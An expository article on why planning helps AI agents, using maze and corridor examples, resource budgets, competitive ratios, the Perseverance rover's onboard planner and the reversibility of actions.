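# Why planning helps an agent: resource use, irreversible steps, real-world time and undesired side effects

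## What is planning, and when could an agent do without it?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a machine can work out a course of action before carrying it out. In the 2007 survey *Current Trends in Automated Planning*, Nau counts among the field's successes the software that controlled NASA's Mars rovers, a program that plans how to bend sheet metal, and Bridge Baron, which won the 1997 world championship of computer bridge with the help of a planner.

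Many machines work without planning. A robot vacuum cleaner bumps into a chair leg, turns and carries on. Acting, seeing what happens and adjusting also works for many harder tasks. Planning first tends to work better when actions use up resources, when some steps can't be undone, when acting takes real-world time, or when actions have unwanted effects. To show why these conditions matter, this section gives exact definitions and then considers a world in which none of the four holds.

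### The parts of a planning problem

An *agent* is a system that observes its environment and chooses actions that change it. *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents* (Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual textbook definition (something that perceives through sensors and acts through actuators) covers every existing AI system. The narrower term *language-model agent* means a language model that runs in a loop, calls tools such as a search engine or a booking service, and reads their results.

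A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, in whatever detail the task needs. An *action* turns one state into another, and usually only some actions are possible in a given state. The *goal* is the state, or any one of a set of states, that the agent should bring about. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. The agent's *model* represents which actions are possible in each state and what they lead to. *Planning* means using a model to choose actions by their predicted results before carrying them out.

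Researchers bundle these parts into a tuple. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, use the standard form for worlds without chance:

$$\Pi = \langle S, A, \gamma, s_0, G \rangle$$

Here $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions, $s_0$ the initial state and $G$ the set of goal states. The transition function $\gamma(s, a)$ gives the state that results from doing action $a$ in state $s$, and is undefined if $a$ is impossible in $s$.

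A maze with six squares is enough to read the tuple through. The lines are open passages; everything else is wall.

```
1 --- 2 --- 3
|           |
4 --- 5     6
```

The agent starts on square 1 and has to get to square 6. The states are the six squares it could be on, the actions are north, south, east and west, $s_0$ is 1 and $G$ is {6}. In the drawing, $\gamma(1, \text{east}) = 2$ and $\gamma(1, \text{south}) = 4$, while $\gamma(1, \text{north})$ has no value. The plan ⟨east, east, south⟩ takes the agent through 2 and 3 to 6. A plan is *executable* if every action in it is possible when its turn comes, and *valid* if it also ends in a goal state. So ⟨south, east⟩ is executable but not valid, since it ends on square 5. The plan ⟨south, east, east⟩ is not executable, because there is a wall between 5 and 6.

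Put this way, planning is only a search for a path through a graph. Nau's survey notes that if the whole graph were written out, there would be little more to say about the simplest kind of planning. But the graph can be far too large to write out. A state made up of 300 independent yes-or-no facts (this door is open, that crate is on the truck) can take $2^{300}$ forms, about $10^{90}$, which is more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Planners therefore describe each action by its preconditions and effects, and generate only the states that the search visits.

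### Why planning needs a model

Planning relies on prediction and search, according to the lecture slides *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Nau, 2025). The planner predicts which state each action would produce and searches the predicted states for a way to the goal. Without $\gamma$ to predict these states, it has nothing to search. An agent on square 1 with no map cannot tell that east leads towards square 6 and south does not. It has to move to find out, which is acting rather than planning.

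Getting $\gamma$ right is often the hard part. *The actor's view of automated planning and acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2014) complains that the field has improved its search algorithms far more than its predictions, and that the usual descriptions of actions are often too abstract to be much use to a system that has to act. In the maze, suppose the agent's map lacks the wall between 5 and 6. Then ⟨south, east, east⟩ looks as good as the correct plan, since both take three moves, and the agent discovers its error on square 5. After walking back and going round, it has done no better than an agent that had no map and guessed wrong.

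A programmer doesn't have to supply the model, though. *Model-free* reinforcement learning trains an agent by reward alone, without giving it a model or building one in. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies such an agent, which pushes boxes onto targets. The agent's internal plans changed when they ran into trouble, for instance when it could not get underneath a box to push it up a corridor. The paper takes this as evidence that the agent predicts and evaluates the consequences of its moves. If that reading is right, the agent has a model in the sense that matters here. Part of a model can also be outside the system that proposes the actions. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) applies the term *world model* to both internal and external representations, and suggests that external memory and state tracking can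 make up for weaknesses in a language model.

### Three ways to get to square 6

In *offline planning* the agent computes a complete plan before the first action. For example, it works out ⟨east, east, south⟩ from the map and then follows that route. The planner receives no information about the actual state while it works, so the plan's success depends on how closely the description matches the world. In *interleaved planning* the agent alternates between planning, acting and observing. If a faulty map has led it to square 5 and it finds a wall where it expected a passage, it makes a new plan from there (back to 1, then through 2 and 3 to 6). This is called *replanning*. An agent *acting directly* chooses each action from the current situation, without predicting where a sequence of actions leads.

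Most planning outside the laboratory is interleaved with acting. Ghallab and colleagues' paper gives the example of a traveller going from Trento to Canberra. The traveller works out the flights in advance and buys some of the tickets, but leaves open where to have lunch at the airport in Milan and how to get from the terminal in Sydney to the bus. Later, a delay in Hong Kong makes the last connection to Canberra impossible, so part of the plan has to change. Their rule is to leave a plan partial as long as the likely mistakes would be less of a burden than the modelling, information gathering and planning needed to prevent them. The traveller can therefore leave lunch undecided but should plan the flights, because an intercontinental ticket for the wrong day is a much more serious mistake than a bad lunch.

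An agent that can act and observe loses nothing, in principle, compared with an offline planner. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove this for deterministic tasks by a short construction. Take any offline planner and build an agent around it. The agent first makes $c$ calls to its environment to read the task, then runs the planner internally, then carries out the steps of the resulting plan $\pi$ one at a time, and finally reports that it is done. Whenever the offline planner would have succeeded, so does this agent, provided its *budget* (the fixed amount of a resource that it cannot exceed, in this case $K$ calls) is large enough:

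$$c + |\pi| + 1 \le K$$

In the test environment, $c$ is 4, so a three-step plan needs eight calls. The construction shows what an agent could do, but experiments are needed to find out whether real agents do it.

Some machines work on their own with little or no deliberation. *Automated Planning and Acting*, a textbook by Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, lists painting and welding robots, vending machines and driverless trains, and adds that in these cases the designer has done the deliberating. Engineers foresaw the situations the machine would meet, built a response to each, and left a person to deal with the rest. The success of such a machine therefore doesn't show that its task needed no planning, since somebody may have planned it years earlier. According to the textbook, a machine needs to deliberate more itself as it becomes more autonomous and its tasks and surroundings become more varied.

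### A world where trying things is enough

Now suppose that actions use no resources, take no time, do no harm and are *reversible*, meaning that later actions can undo their effects. In general, undoing an action may use resources, but here it doesn't.

Suppose an agent with no map starts on square 1 and follows one rule: it takes a passage it has not tried, and if there is none, it goes back the way it came. The agent must remember where it has been, but it does not have to predict what lies ahead. If it is unlucky and goes south first, it walks to 4 and 5, finds nothing, returns to 1, and then reaches 6 by way of 2 and 3. That takes seven moves, against three for the planner. In any finite maze, an agent with this rule walks each passage at most twice, once in each direction, so with $m$ passages it finishes within $2m$ moves. If it ends up back at the start with nothing left to try, it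 has learned that the goal is unreachable. Even an agent with no memory, which picks at random among the open passages, eventually reaches square 6, though in this maze it needs 21 moves on average.

In such a world, the difference between 3, 7 and 21 moves doesn't matter, because the extra moves use no resources, take no time and change nothing in the maze. The maze does have to stay the same while the agent explores, and the agent has to recognise square 6 when it gets there. The agent is in effect running the planner's search in the world itself. By the end it also has a map of everything it walked through, which it could use to plan its next trip.

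Some everyday situations come close to this. Ghallab and colleagues' textbook gives the example of a hotel guest who leaves the breakfast table for his room, sees that the lift is on another floor, and takes the stairs. After a few steps he notices that he has left his key behind and goes back for it. He had no plan and did not need one. Ghallab and colleagues observe that small mistakes and second attempts often take less time and effort than thorough deliberation would.

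### Taking the assumptions away one at a time

Suppose the agent's battery lasts for five moves. The planner still arrives with two moves left. The explorer that went south first returns to square 1 with one move left, uses it to reach square 2, and stops there. The maze is the same, but the wrong turn now uses up moves that the explorer needed for the right route. An agent with a map could have worked out that the turn was wrong before moving.

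If the battery is unlimited again but the step from 1 to 4 is a drop too high to climb, the explorer that goes south first will never reach square 6, however many moves it makes, because its rule depended on being able to go back. A state from which the goal is out of reach is a *dead end*, and *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (2024) identifies irreversible changes to the world as the way agents reach one. *TAPE* (2026) illustrates this with the puzzle game Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one push against the wrong wall can make the puzzle unsolvable.

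Whether an action is irreversible depends partly on what the agent can do. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026), which covers planning for a robot on the Moon, defines an irreversible action relative to the robot's own skills. Damage to a connector is irreversible for a rover that has no skill for replacing it, even if a maintenance crew could. An irreversible step is not always a mistake. If the drop were between 3 and 6, every successful route would include it.

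If each move takes an hour, the explorer loses four hours to bad luck, and if the door of square 6 closes after five hours, the explorer misses the goal. But planning takes time too. An agent that thinks for six hours about a three-hour walk has gained nothing, so planning helps here only if the agent can think faster than it walks. In the lunar case, sensing also uses mission time, and each act of sensing has a deadline by which it must start, so even an agent that only wants to gather information has to decide in advance what is worth looking at.

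For the last assumption, suppose the floor of square 4 is covered in wet paint. The explorer walks in, finds nothing further on and walks back to square 1. Under the tuple above, it is now in exactly the state it started in, because a state records only the agent's position. The footprints it left are a *side effect*, a change the agent causes that is not part of its goal. A planner with the same tuple would avoid the paint only because the short route happens to lie elsewhere. Planning reliably protects the floor only if the model represents the paint and the objective penalizes the damage. The battery example did not need both, because the agent's own goal already gave it a reason to take the battery into account.

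In all four cases, planning moves the exploring into a model, where the assumptions mostly hold. The agent can go south in the model, find the wall and start again from square 1, with the battery full and the paint untouched. Only the assumption about time fails, because computation takes time (and electricity).

### Where the four conditions come from

This list of four reasons is drawn from separate strands of the literature, not from a single author's theory. General arguments for planning tend to be less specific. The preface to the textbook *Automated Planning* mentions tasks with demanding safety or efficiency requirements. *Position* (2024), a paper on the planning abilities of language models, warns that acting without being able to plan is "surely a recipe for unpleasant consequences".

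Planning researchers made several assumptions that they later dropped. Nau's survey lists those of *classical planning*, the simplified form that dominated the field for most of its history. The system has finitely many states, the agent can observe them fully, each action has one definite outcome, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. The goal is only to end in one of certain states, so it can't specify states to avoid or measure how good a route is. A plan is a simple sequence of actions, actions have no duration, and the planner ignores whatever happens in the world while it is planning.

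These assumptions make the planner's work easier, but some of them also remove reasons for planning. If actions take no time and every route to the goal is equally good, the planner can ignore delay, resource use and side effects, and only irreversibility remains as a reason to plan. A modeller can bring fuel back in by including the fuel level in the state, but if there is nowhere to refuel, each move then becomes irreversible, so the four conditions overlap. Practical problems bring the missing reasons back. According to Nau, Mars exploration and sheet-metal bending satisfy none of the classical assumptions.

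### The database on the old server

All four conditions apply when an agent has to move a company's customer database to a new server and delete the old copy. The move costs money, the deletion is permanent, and copying takes hours. Another team's reports also rely on the old copy, but nobody has told the agent about them.

An agent that acts directly might start copying, discover hours later that the new disk is too small, and have to start again on a larger one. Or it might finish the copy, delete the original as instructed, and learn that the original was still in use only when the reports stop working.

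An agent that plans could do just as badly. If its states record only which server holds the data, then ⟨copy, check, delete⟩ is a valid plan, because every step is possible and the last one reaches the goal. But the plan still breaks the reports. To avoid this, the agent needs a model that includes the reports, an objective that includes keeping them running, and an extra step before the deletion that points them to the new server. It can learn that the reports depend on the old server by reading that server's access logs. This changes nothing, but the agent has to do it before deleting the server.

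## How does planning save resources?

An agent that takes a wrong turn usually uses resources both going the wrong way and coming back. How much it gains by planning to avoid wrong turns depends on whether it only needs to keep its use of a resource low or has a fixed amount available.

### Costs and budgets

A *cost* is a quantity the agent should keep low, and each extra unit makes a plan worse. A route that burns 12 litres of fuel is slightly worse than one that burns 11. A *budget* only sets a limit. With 11 litres in the tank, the 12-litre route is useless, while routes that burn 5 and 11 litres are equally good.

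Budgets matter in practice because, as Nakhost, Hoffmann and Müller (2012) note in *Resource-Constrained Planning*, the main aim is often to finish early or to collect a lot of data, and a resource such as fuel only sets a limit. They study *consumable* resources, which the agent cannot replenish, such as the energy of an underwater robot or the money in a fixed project budget.

Researchers usually describe planning problems to a planner in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A move in the maze from the previous section, with a battery, might look like this:

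```
(:action move
  :parameters (?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at ?from) (passage ?from ?to)
                     (>= (battery) 1))
  :effect (and (not (at ?from)) (at ?to)
               (decrease (battery) 1)
               (increase (total-cost) 1)))

(:metric minimize (total-cost))
```

The two battery lines express the budget. Each move requires at least one unit of charge and uses one up. The `total-cost` and `minimize` lines express the cost. Without the `minimize` line, any route within the battery's charge is acceptable. A planner without the battery lines still looks for a short route, but if the shortest takes 20 moves, it returns that route even though the real battery lasts for only five moves.

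Nakhost and colleagues write the same thing more compactly. Let $i(r)$ be the initial amount of resource $r$ and $u(a, r)$ the amount that action $a$ consumes. Each action then has the extra precondition that the remaining amount is at least $u(a, r)$. Since nothing refills the supply, these step-by-step checks amount to a single condition on the whole plan $\langle a_1, \dots, a_m \rangle$ for each resource:

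$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} u(a_j, r) \le i(r)$$

If the agent can recharge, adding up the energy gained and used is not enough, because the order of the steps also matters. A rover may have enough energy for the whole day, counting what it will gain at noon, and still run out at eleven.

For planners that cannot handle numbers, a modeller can replace a quantity with one yes-or-no fact per level ("the battery is at 5", "the battery is at 4"). They can also replace a limit on a resource with the aim of using as little of it as possible. In one test, Nakhost and colleagues removed the fuel limit, had the planner LAMA search for plans that used less and less fuel, and counted the task as solved if the resulting plan fit the original supply.

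### Three corridors

Suppose three corridors, each 3 units long, leave a junction, and the goal is at the end of one. An agent without a map tries them in random order. If its first choice is right, it walks 3 units. If its second is right, it walks 3 units into the wrong corridor, 3 back and 3 into the right one, for a total of 9. If its third is right, it walks 15. The three cases are equally likely, so the average is 9. An agent with a map that shows the goal walks 3 units every time.

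With $k$ corridors of length $L$, the agent without a map enters $(k-1)/2$ wrong ones on average and walks $2L$ for each, so its average cost is

$$L + \frac{k-1}{2} \cdot 2L = kL$$

and its worst case is $(2k-1)L$. The agent with the map still walks $L$, so the saving grows with the number of choices.

Now suppose both agents have a budget of 10 units. The agent with the map always succeeds. The other succeeds two times in three, since 3 and 9 fit the budget and 15 does not. Its average use falls from 9 units to 7, but only because in the unlucky case it gives up after 9 units, at the end of the second wrong corridor, instead of using 15 to succeed. Per success, it uses 10.5 units.

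How much an agent should use to get information also depends on whether it wants to keep its average resource use low or stay within a budget. Suppose getting the map uses 7 units. An agent that only wants low average use should not get it, because the total would be 7 + 3 = 10 units, more than the average of 9 without the map. An agent with a budget of 10 units should get it, because the map raises its chance of success from two thirds to certainty.

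A less informative map also helps. If the agent knows that the goal is in the left corridor with probability 60%, the middle one with 30% and the right one with 10%, it can plan to try them in that order. It then uses 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.1 × 15 = 6 units on average, and if it has 10 units, it reaches the goal with probability 90%.

### Exploring without a map

Computer scientists measure the price of missing information with the *competitive ratio*, the cost of the path the agent travels divided by the best cost with full knowledge:

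$$\text{competitive ratio} = \frac{\text{cost of the path travelled}}{\text{cost of the best path with full knowledge}}$$

In the corridors the ratio is 15/3 = 5 at worst and 3 on average. It can be far higher in larger networks, especially if the agent cannot turn round. *Lower and Upper Competitive Bounds for Online Directed Graph Exploration* (Foerster and Wattenhofer, 2015) studies a searcher in an unknown city of one-way streets. When the searcher arrives at a junction, it sees the length of each street leaving it and which junction that street leads to, but nothing beyond. It has to visit all $n$ junctions and return to its starting point.

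In a city with $n$ junctions, no searcher that lacks a map and follows a fixed rule can guarantee a cost below $n - 1$ times that of a searcher with a map. The proof uses a city where free streets lead from the starting point to all the other junctions, which look identical. Free one-way streets also link these junctions in a chain, and the only street back to the start runs from the end of the chain and costs 1 unit. A searcher with a map drives to the head of the chain, follows it to the end and returns, for 1 unit in total. A searcher without one may pick the last junction in the chain first, and can then only return to the start for 1 unit. Next it may pick the second-to-last junction, and so on. In the worst case it takes the return street $n - 1$ times.

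A simple greedy rule, which always takes the shortest route to an unvisited junction, never does worse than this, so the bound is exact. Random choices help a searcher in this city, but they also do badly in another city. The table gives the best ratio a searcher can guarantee, averaged over its choices if it chooses at random.

| Task in an unknown one-way network | Fixed rule | Random choices |
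|---|---|---|
| Visit every junction, any street costs | $n - 1$ | between $n/4$ and $n - 1$ |
| Visit every junction, each street costs 1 | $\frac{n}{2} + \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{n}$ | between $\frac{n}{8} + \frac{3}{4} - \frac{1}{n}$ and $\frac{n}{2} + \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{n}$ |
| Find one junction, each street costs 1 | between $\frac{(n-1)^2}{4} - \frac{n-1}{4} - \frac{1}{2}$ and $\frac{n^2}{4} - \frac{n}{4}$ | between $\frac{n^2}{16} - \frac{n}{8} + 1$ and $\frac{n^2}{4} - \frac{n}{4}$ |

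The last row is the most similar to the corridors. With 100 junctions and a fixed rule, the ratio is between 2,425 and 2,475, so the searcher may drive nearly 5,000 streets to find a place two streets away. The ratio grows with the square of $n$ because the searcher can make many wrong choices and may have a long way back from each. If streets can have any cost, the ratio for this task has no upper limit. But if every street runs both ways at the same cost, the greedy rule's ratio for visiting every junction grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

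These are worst cases, and real cities aren't laid out to mislead drivers. But the bounds hold even for a searcher with unlimited memory and computing power, because it lacks information about the network. Knowing the coordinates of the junctions it sees would improve its ratio by at most a constant factor. Even with a map, finding the shortest tour through a one-way network is a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is very hard to solve exactly when the network is large. The results also assume that every junction can be reached from every other; otherwise, one wrong street could make the loss unlimited.

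### When the budget is barely enough

How much a wrong turn matters also depends on how much the agent has to spare. Nakhost and colleagues measure this with a number $C$, the *constrainedness* of the problem. With a single resource, it is the available budget divided by the minimum needed:

$$C = \frac{i(r)}{M}$$

Here $M$ is the smallest amount of the resource with which any plan can reach the goal. In the corridors with a budget of 10, $C$ is 10/3, or about 3.3. At $C = 1$ only the most economical plan works, and below 1 no plan does. An agent whose competitive ratio is at most 5 uses at most $5M$, so it is sure to succeed if $C$ is at least 5. If $C$ is lower, it may need luck or a map to reach the goal.

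With several resources there may be no single minimum, because more of one can make up for less of another. Suppose two trucks have to deliver some parcels. Truck A could deliver them alone with 6 litres of fuel, truck B could do it alone with 8, or they could share the delivery with 3 litres each. Nakhost and colleagues define $C$ as the largest number by which one can divide all the supplies at once and still leave the task solvable. If A has 6 litres and B has 4, $C$ is 4/3, because dividing by 4/3 leaves A with 4.5 litres and B with exactly the 3 it needs for the shared delivery.

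Nakhost and colleagues built 450 problems in three domains to test planners. In one domain, trucks deliver packages on a limited supply of fuel. In another, a buyer with a fixed sum of money must get a list of products from markets with different prices. In the third, rovers collect rock samples and images on a limited energy supply. The team used specially written solvers to compute the smallest supply that each base problem required. They then raised the supply in steps from $C = 1$ to 1.5, and also to 2 in two of the domains, without changing anything else. Each planner had 30 or 40 minutes per problem.

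Most planners that look for any workable plan, rather than the best one, did very well with plentiful supplies and very badly as $C$ approached 1. Many of them estimate the distance to the goal with a simplification called *delete relaxation*, in which whatever was once true stays true. The estimate is quick to compute, but it treats a truck that once had a full tank as always having one, so it does not account for the fuel a route uses. Delete relaxation cannot be the whole explanation, though, because two planners that use a different method declined in much the same way.

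Planners that guarantee an optimal plan were less affected by scarce fuel, but only on the small delivery problems. They solved none of the larger delivery problems and none of the problems in the other two domains.

The planner that did best overall on tight budgets, Arvand2, relies less on the faulty estimate. It takes many random walks through the model and evaluates only the state at the end of each. If a search gets stuck, it can restart from a state partway along a promising earlier attempt, when there was still fuel left. Close to $C = 1$, it often solved at least six times as many problems as its rivals, although a few of them matched or beat it in some domains. It did worse on the general problems of the 2011 planning competition, solving 51%, against 66% for the version without its two changes. One of the changes caused the loss, and with only the other, the planner solved 68%.

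Tight budgets make planning both more necessary and more difficult. An agent with a large reserve can often explore without running out, but one with almost no reserve needs a nearly perfect plan, which is the hardest kind to find. These experiments tested only whether planners could find a plan. The planners knew exactly how much fuel every action would use, which engineers rarely know in practice.

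### The planner on Perseverance

A plan that budgets all the available energy fails if an activity uses more than expected. Operators therefore leave a margin, but the margin can also waste resources. Engineers on Earth traditionally gave each activity of the Mars rover Curiosity a fixed start time and a generous duration. Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022) report in *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* that activities in several of Curiosity's science campaigns finished more than 20% early on average. The rover then stayed awake until the next start time. With shorter margins, activities would have been more likely to run late, and a late activity could cancel the next one and everything that depended on it. The margins kept such cancellations to fewer than one plan in a hundred.

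While Perseverance, Curiosity's successor, is awake, its computer and other systems draw more power than its generator supplies, so the battery drains even if the rover does nothing else. The battery recharges while the rover sleeps. A pessimistic forecast of the battery's charge can also reduce the amount of science a rover does. JPL (2022), the NASA laboratory that operates both rovers, gives an example from Curiosity's 1,170th Martian day. The predicted charge was too low, so the team dropped one sample-handling task and shortened the weather measurements.

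Since October 2023, Perseverance has made part of its own plan. People on Earth choose the activities and set their constraints, and the onboard planner schedules them, along with sleep and heating. The rover has to warm its motors and instruments before it can use them safely. Heating takes longer and uses more energy early in the day, and two activities in the same part of the rover can share one warm-up.

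The planner considers the activities in order of priority. For each, it finds the times that satisfy the constraints, adds the necessary heating, and checks whether any sleep schedule would keep the battery within its limits. If so, it accepts the activity and does not move it again during that round. This method can miss a better schedule, but it keeps the computation small enough for the rover's computer.

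Operators set a minimum and a maximum charge for the rover's battery, as well as the charge that must remain when the next plan takes over. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) gives the minimum as 40%, which limits how long a drive the team can plan. The generator recharges the battery while the rover sleeps, so the order of activities matters. Two drives that would use too much charge in one morning may be possible if the rover sleeps between them.

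The rover replans when it wakes up, when an activity fails or ends sufficiently early or late, and at regular intervals. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, counts 10,688 scheduling rounds over 656 Martian days up to 25 September 2025, or about 16 a day. In the early months, the planner could change when activities ran but not their order. If activities finished early, the rover went to sleep sooner. Later, operators also let the planner change the order and add optional activities if enough time and energy were left. Waldram mentions that the rover filmed dust devils two hours earlier than planned, at a better time of day for seeing them.

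Before the planner went into use, *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* projected that it could cut energy use by up to 20% and let the rover complete some science campaigns in 25% fewer days. The published results don't test those figures directly. Chien reports that over more than 300 Martian days the rover carried out 96% of its optional activities, which added about 7.7% to the regular ones, but he calls the analysis informal. He thinks the more valuable result is that the rover now needs fewer days set aside only for recharging. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, also say the energy savings allowed more time for driving and sampling. No second rover did the same work without the planner, so the totals since deployment, including 17.4 kilometres driven and eight rock cores, don't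 show how much the planner contributed.

Some of the saved energy also goes to waste. According to Waldram, the forecasts made on Earth still predict a lower charge than the rover has, so the team requests less activity than the rover could carry out. Once the battery is full, it cannot store the surplus, and the onboard planner sometimes keeps the computer running to avoid overcharging. Adding optional activities, improving the forecasts and permitting a lower charge would all help to use the surplus.

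### Tool calls as a budget

The same arithmetic applies to a language-model agent, which uses money and tool calls rather than fuel. In the test environment of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, a three-step plan needs at least eight calls, so a limit of ten makes $C$, the ratio of the limit to the minimum, 10/8, or 1.25. The two spare calls allow only one wrong step and one step to undo it. Four of the eight calls are for reading the task, which is the equivalent of buying the map. Working out the three steps internally uses computation but no calls.

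*Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* measured the resource use of two complete agent systems, OpenClaw and NanoBot. Each attempted the same 100 tasks once. OpenClaw completed 31% and NanoBot 25%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. In a more detailed set of 23 tasks, each fully completed 26%, but OpenClaw took about three times as long on average and its peak memory use was about 19 times as high. OpenClaw's greater resource use therefore did not clearly improve its completion rate.

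The comparison does not show whether planning saves resources. It compared whole systems, so differences in planning are mixed up with differences in tools, memory and software design. It also recorded time and memory use rather than how well an agent used a limited amount of money or number of calls. It does include a real case of the false economy in the corridors. NanoBot came out ahead on 18 of the 23 tasks when the study considered results and resources together, but on ten of those 18, both systems failed and NanoBot just used fewer resources.

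A fair test of planning under a budget would have to count both completed tasks and calls, including the calls that support planning. According to the paper, search, outside planners and automatic checks all add calls. If a task needs eight calls and the limit is nine, one extra check uses the only spare call.

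## Why do irreversible steps favour planning?

Ample resources let an agent recover from many mistakes, but they do not help after one it cannot undo. A rover that drives over a cliff is lost even if its battery is full. An agent therefore has reason to look ahead before an irreversible step, even when it has plenty of every resource.

### Reversible actions, dead ends and safe exploration

An action is reversible in a state if later actions can lead back to exactly that state. In the notation of the maze, where $\gamma(s, a)$ is the result of doing action $a$ in state $s$, this means that some sequence of actions $\pi$ satisfies

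$$\gamma(\gamma(s, a), \pi) = s$$

Here $\gamma(s', \pi)$ is the state reached by carrying out the whole sequence $\pi$ from $s'$. An action can be reversible even if the agent can't return by the same route. Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, give the example of trucks on one-way roads. A truck that has driven from A to B cannot turn round, but if one road leads from B to C and another from C to A, it can return through C, so the drive from A to B is still reversible.

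If an agent can reach its goal, a reversible action cannot lead it into a dead end, because the agent can go back and take its original route.

Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* calls an environment *safely explorable* if some goal state is reachable from every state the agent can reach. The six-square maze with two-way passages has this property. So does any environment where a goal is reachable and every action is reversible. A hill where every path leads down to the same village is safely explorable too, even if nobody can climb back up. But if the step from square 1 to square 4 is a drop, the maze is no longer safely explorable, because squares 4 and 5 become dead ends.

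### Impossible to undo, or only expensive

Suppose a step is wrong one time in ten. If the mistake can be undone at a loss of 4 units, an agent that takes the step without checking loses 0.4 units on average. If the mistake instead makes a goal worth 100 units permanently unreachable, the average loss is 10. A check that always catches the mistake is therefore worth up to 0.4 units in the first case and up to 10 in the second, so planning effort that would be wasted on a reversible step can be worthwhile for an irreversible one.

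The difference between reversible and irreversible mistakes grows with the length of the task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a 5% chance of a mistake. If the agent can undo each mistake with two extra moves, it makes about two extra moves on average. If each mistake leads to a dead end, the agent finishes only 36% of the time, since $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$.

Whether an action is hard or impossible to undo depends on the resources the agent has left. An undo that uses 6 litres of fuel is impossible with 5 litres in the tank. It also depends on what the model records. If the state includes fuel that the truck cannot replace, no drive is reversible under the strict definition. Daum, Torralba and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, therefore also test a weaker condition, that the agent can always get back to a state at least as good as the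 one it left. A rover that returns to its starting point with more charge than before would pass this test but fail the strict one.

### Two worlds that look the same

An agent without a model cannot be sure of avoiding dead ends, however clever it is. Russell and Norvig prove this with an *adversary argument*. Imagine an agent in front of two identical doors. One leads to the goal and the other to a pit with no way out, and there are two possible worlds:

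```
World A:   left door -> goal     right door -> pit
World B:   left door -> pit      right door -> goal
```

Until the agent goes through a door, it sees the same things in both worlds. An agent that follows a fixed rule therefore makes the same choice in both, and in one of them that choice leads to the pit. The argument gets its name from an imaginary opponent who builds the world while the agent explores it and puts the pit behind whichever door the agent chooses.

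Choosing at random helps only a little. If the agent goes left with probability $p$, it succeeds with probability $p$ in world A and $1 - p$ in world B, so its chance is no better than one half in at least one of them. If it must make ten such choices in a row and tosses a fair coin for each, it succeeds less than one time in a thousand. An agent that refuses to choose avoids the pit but never reaches the goal.

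An agent can choose the right door if its model lets it distinguish world A from world B. Even without a complete map, it would be enough to know that pits are cold and that a draught under a door means cold air behind it. Many real dangers give such signs, and Yousef's Notes' *Online Search Agents*, a student's summary of the subject, lists two that do, cliffs and one-way streets. The adversary argument is about the worst case, in which there are no signs or the agent can't interpret them. A false model doesn't protect the agent either, since an agent that mistakes world B for world A walks into the pit.

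The argument also shows that an agent without a model can't guarantee a finite competitive ratio where there may be dead ends. This ratio is the cost of the path the agent travels divided by the best cost with full knowledge. In one of the two worlds, a fixed rule leads the agent to the pit, where it can no longer reach the goal, so the ratio is infinite. Random choices don't help, because any chance of an infinite cost makes the average infinite.

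Now suppose the pit has a ladder that takes 1,000 units to climb, while going through a door takes 1. An agent that picks the wrong door uses 1 + 1,000 + 1 = 1,002 units to reach a goal that was 1 unit away. That ratio is very high but finite, since the agent still reaches the goal.

### How a planner can test whether an action is reversible

If an agent knows which of its actions are reversible, it can try those freely and plan carefully only for the rest. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) gives a general definition of reversibility that a planner can check. Let $S$ be the set of states of interest, for example all states that a working day could produce. An action $a$ is *$S$-reversible* if, for every state $s$ in $S$ in which $a$ is possible, there is a sequence $\pi$ of actions that leads back to $s$, so that $\gamma(\gamma(s, a), \pi) =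 s$. It is *uniformly* $S$-reversible if the same sequence, called the *reverse plan*, works for all these states. An action is *universally* reversible if it is $S$-reversible when $S$ contains every state that can be described.

In the truck example, if the trucks can always use the roads, "drive to C, drive to A" reverses the drive from A to B in every state. Chrpa and colleagues then add a rule that each location has room for only one truck, so this reverse plan fails whenever another truck is at C. The drive is still uniformly reversible in the states where A holds only the departing truck and C is free, but it is no longer universally reversible. An agent that relies on this plan to return has to check that C is free before it sets off.

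Testing whether an action is reversible is about as hard as planning. *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2020 result that, for actions with one definite outcome, deciding whether an action is reversible in a set of states described by a logical formula is *PSPACE-complete*. Deciding whether a planning problem has any solution is also PSPACE-complete. Such problems are among the hardest a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the description, and all known methods for solving them can take exponentially long on some inputs.

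*On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (2026), by the same researchers, shows why testing whether an action is reversible cannot be easier than testing whether a planning problem has a solution. Its construction adds three things to any planning problem: a new state, an action "start" that leads from the new state to the problem's initial state, and an action "end" that leads from any goal state back to the new state. The only way to undo "start" is to solve the problem and then do "end". So "start" is reversible exactly when the problem has a solution, and a fast test for reversibility would also be a fast test for whether any given planning problem has a solution.

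Looking only for short reverse plans makes the reversibility test easier, but according to Morak and colleagues it is still harder than looking for a short ordinary plan. An ordinary plan has to work from one initial state, while the test needs a way back for every state in $S$.

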